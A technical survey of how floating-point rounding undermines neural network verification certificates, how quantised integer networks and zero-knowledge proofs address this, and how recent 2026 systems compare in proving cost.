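A neuron also adds up a list of numbers, so even a trivial symmetry can change its output. Suppose the three numbers come from three neurons in the previous layer. Swapping the second and third neurons along with their weights leaves the function unchanged in real arithmetic, but on a machine that adds from left to right, it changes the result from 0 to 1. Errors this large are unusual, but knowing a network's parameters up to reordering isn't enough to determine its exact output on a real machine.

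The user often can't choose the order of addition. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, and Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the result can change with the software routine and with the number of requests the machine processes together. In a language model, a tiny difference can change the next word and then everything after it.

Rounding can also break a property that holds in real arithmetic. The SoftSign function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use instead of the ReLU, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a counterexample in single precision, where the computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286 because the denominator rounds up.

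### Certificates that rounding invalidates

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a certificate false. They tested five standard ways of running the same networks on CPUs and GPUs, and for each one found inputs on which the network violated a property that a verifier had reported as proved. They concluded that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against someone who can choose the inputs or the weights.

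In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues extended this conclusion to verifiers that handle their own rounding errors correctly. Such a verifier's bounds may always contain the exact real-number output, but the deployed network's output can still lie outside them. For the three-term sum, "exactly 1" is a correct bound in real arithmetic, yet a machine that adds from left to right outputs 0. They found that none of the verifiers they tested gave guarantees that held across deployment environments, which differ in precision and order of operations. They also argued that such guarantees take much more computation.

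For ordinary networks, the practical risk of false certificates seems small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for them on three normally trained image classifiers and found none at the usual perturbation sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3. Murray did find some at perturbations of about 0.000002 or less, which are too small to matter in practice.

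However, the size of the rounding errors depends on the weights, and a verifier that assumes real arithmetic doesn't check how large they are. When Murray considered a supplier who chooses the weights maliciously, some certificates for ordinary test images were false at the usual perturbation sizes. An auditor who doesn't trust the supplier therefore can't rely on rounding errors being small.

### Borderline counterexamples

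Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge, as the organisers of the verification competition found. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions to within a small tolerance. According to Ladner and colleagues, this rule could lead the competition to count a true property as false.

For example, the output of the network σ(x) is always below 1.00005 for inputs from 0 to 1. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 counts as a counterexample to this property. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

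The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output exactly meets the conditions for a violation, the counterexample is correct and shows that any tool claiming a proof was wrong. If the output misses those conditions by at most 0.0001, the organisers put the result in a separate class. The tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers can't use its answer to penalise other tools.

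In the example, the rules reject x = 1.0001. A tool that submits x = 1 gets full points because the output, 1, misses by only 0.00005, and so does a tool that proves the property. Tools therefore don't lose points for rounding errors, but the rule doesn't determine which tool is right. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output also contains rounding errors, so another machine might classify the same counterexample differently.

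The rule applies only to counterexamples. According to Murray, many leading verifiers, including the competition's winner, assume that both the network and their own calculations use real arithmetic. Their proofs are therefore about the network as computed in real arithmetic.

### What it costs to account for rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying slightly more than necessary does not guarantee robustness, because nobody has shown that the extra margin covers the rounding errors. For example, if robustness is proved for ε = 0.1 and claimed only for ε = 0.09999, the margin of 0.00001 may still be too small.

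Murray instead proves how large the rounding errors can be. In the earlier Lipschitz test, the margin at the input only has to exceed Kε, where K is the margin's Lipschitz bound. With rounding, it must satisfy

margin > Kε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the certified input and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. If the margin is 0.5, K = 1 and ε = 0.3, the certificate survives as long as E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.2.

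The stricter test takes only a few milliseconds per input, but fewer inputs pass it. On five of Murray's six test sets, the share of certified inputs fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points in single precision. On the CIFAR-10 photographs it fell from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent, mainly because the bound on rounding errors grows with the size of the input vector, which is large for these photographs compared with the perturbation. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raised the share to about 33 per cent.

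The results depend heavily on numerical precision. In double precision, allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of inputs the method certified. In half precision, which uses 16 bits per number, the method certified no inputs. ERAN, another verifier that models rounding, proved almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers in its standard single-precision analysis.

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. C code specifies more details, such as the order of additions, than the usual network file formats do. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such programs, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a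 time.

### Networks that use integers

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem with the order of addition. A quantised network stores its weights and neuron outputs as small integers, each representing a multiple of a fixed step. Adding integers is exact in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers is at most 2²⁹ in size, so it fits in 32 bits.

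The network still has to round when it converts a large sum back into a small integer, but it can do so by a fixed rule, which the verifier must include in its calculations. Mistry, Saha and Biswas do this in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* by describing the integer operations bit for bit and passing the resulting constraints to optimisation software. Binarised networks are an extreme case, since their weights and neuron outputs take only two values. Researchers are still looking for faster ways to verify them, as in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025).

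Quantisation produces a different network from the one the developer trained. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to exact integer arithmetic. The integer version's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's in 86.3 per cent of positions. For two newer models, accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. A certificate for the original model wouldn't cover any of these integer versions, so developers have to quantise first and certify afterwards.

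The uniqueness theorems don't carry over to integer networks either. Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 3, and a neuron multiplies it by a weight, divides by 8 and rounds down. The weights 6 and 7 both give the outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2, so they define the same function, but no rescaling or reordering turns one into the other. As with real numbers, certification doesn't require the weights to be unique.

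### Tying a claim to particular weights

Even a certificate that accounts for rounding guarantees nothing if the provider runs a different network. If the weights are public, anyone can compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short value that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the hash of the certified file. Matching hashes show that the two files are the same, but not that the provider is running the network they contain.

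If the weights are secret, the provider can publish a commitment instead. The commitment must reveal nothing about the weights, and the provider must be unable to claim later that it belongs to different weights (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*). During the audit, the provider proves that the committed weights have the certified property, without revealing them. When the network is in use, the provider proves in the same way that each answer to a customer came from those weights.

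This doesn't require identifiable parameters, because a commitment fixes a list of numbers, not a function. If the provider swaps two neurons, the new weights no longer match the commitment, even though they compute the same function in real arithmetic.

These zero-knowledge proofs rewrite the network's computation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose a false equation. To make this fast, the programs calculate modulo a prime number, but this could let a false sum pass the check. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 equals 1. Solberg's system, Sable, therefore also proves that the numbers stay too small for this to happen.

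### Proofs about hidden weights in 2026

In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) present PANDA, a system that proves a network is robust while keeping its weights hidden. PANDA first runs CROWN, a method based on linear relaxations, as usual. The cryptographic proof then only has to show that the relaxations are valid. For a ReLU neuron whose input ranges from l to u, it shows that the upper line meets the ReLU's graph at l and u and that the lower line has an allowed slope.

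For a ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters, running CROWN with a proof took nearly four minutes, compared with 0.44 seconds for CROWN alone. The proof covers a quantised version of the calculation. Experiments, rather than a theorem, support extending the result to the original network. The researchers timed versions of the proofs without zero knowledge, and estimate that adding it would multiply the proving time by a small constant.

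A provider can also prove a network's average score on a test set. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a language model's weights before the auditor chooses the test data. The provider then proves the model's score or average loss on those data, using an integer copy of the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds. If each of 10,000 test questions needed a separate proof that took this long, the audit would take about 15 days on one machine.

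The order of the steps is essential. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knows the test data in advance can pass an audit with over 99 per cent accuracy and still get less than 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source. The cryptographic proof is still valid, but it covers only the known data, and Hoeffding's inequality can't be used to extend the score to new data. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier proposals and found six at least partly vulnerable.

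Proofs of individual answers now cover much larger models. Sable's proofs cover all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, including every rounding step and the choice of each token. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable is meant for open models because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. *Maverick* (2026) reports how long FlashProve takes to prove a single token.

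| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | Robustness around one input | 2.9 million | 226 s | 10 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on chosen text (main operations only) | 13 billion | 131 s | under 0.5 s |
| Sable | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 19 s |
| FlashProve | One token after 1,024 others | 400.7 billion | 58.8 s | about 21 s |

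These times aren't directly comparable, because the statements and the hardware differ. PANDA ran on a single processor core, for example, while Sable and FlashProve used powerful graphics processors.

Checks that need less computation give weaker assurance. *TAO* (2025) accepts an answer if each operation's result lies within a rounding tolerance, so providers can keep their usual fast software, but the check doesn't establish the exact output. Secure hardware can confirm which program is running without any proof about the calculation, so the user has to trust the hardware and whoever approves the program. In Anthropic's design for such a system, the server that holds the encryption keys approves the program.

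A certificate can be combined with proofs of individual answers only if both refer to the same commitment and the same integer calculation. PANDA's main tests used 14-bit numbers, whereas Sable multiplies 8-bit ones. Even if both started from the same trained network, a robustness proof for the 14-bit version wouldn't cover answers from the 8-bit version.
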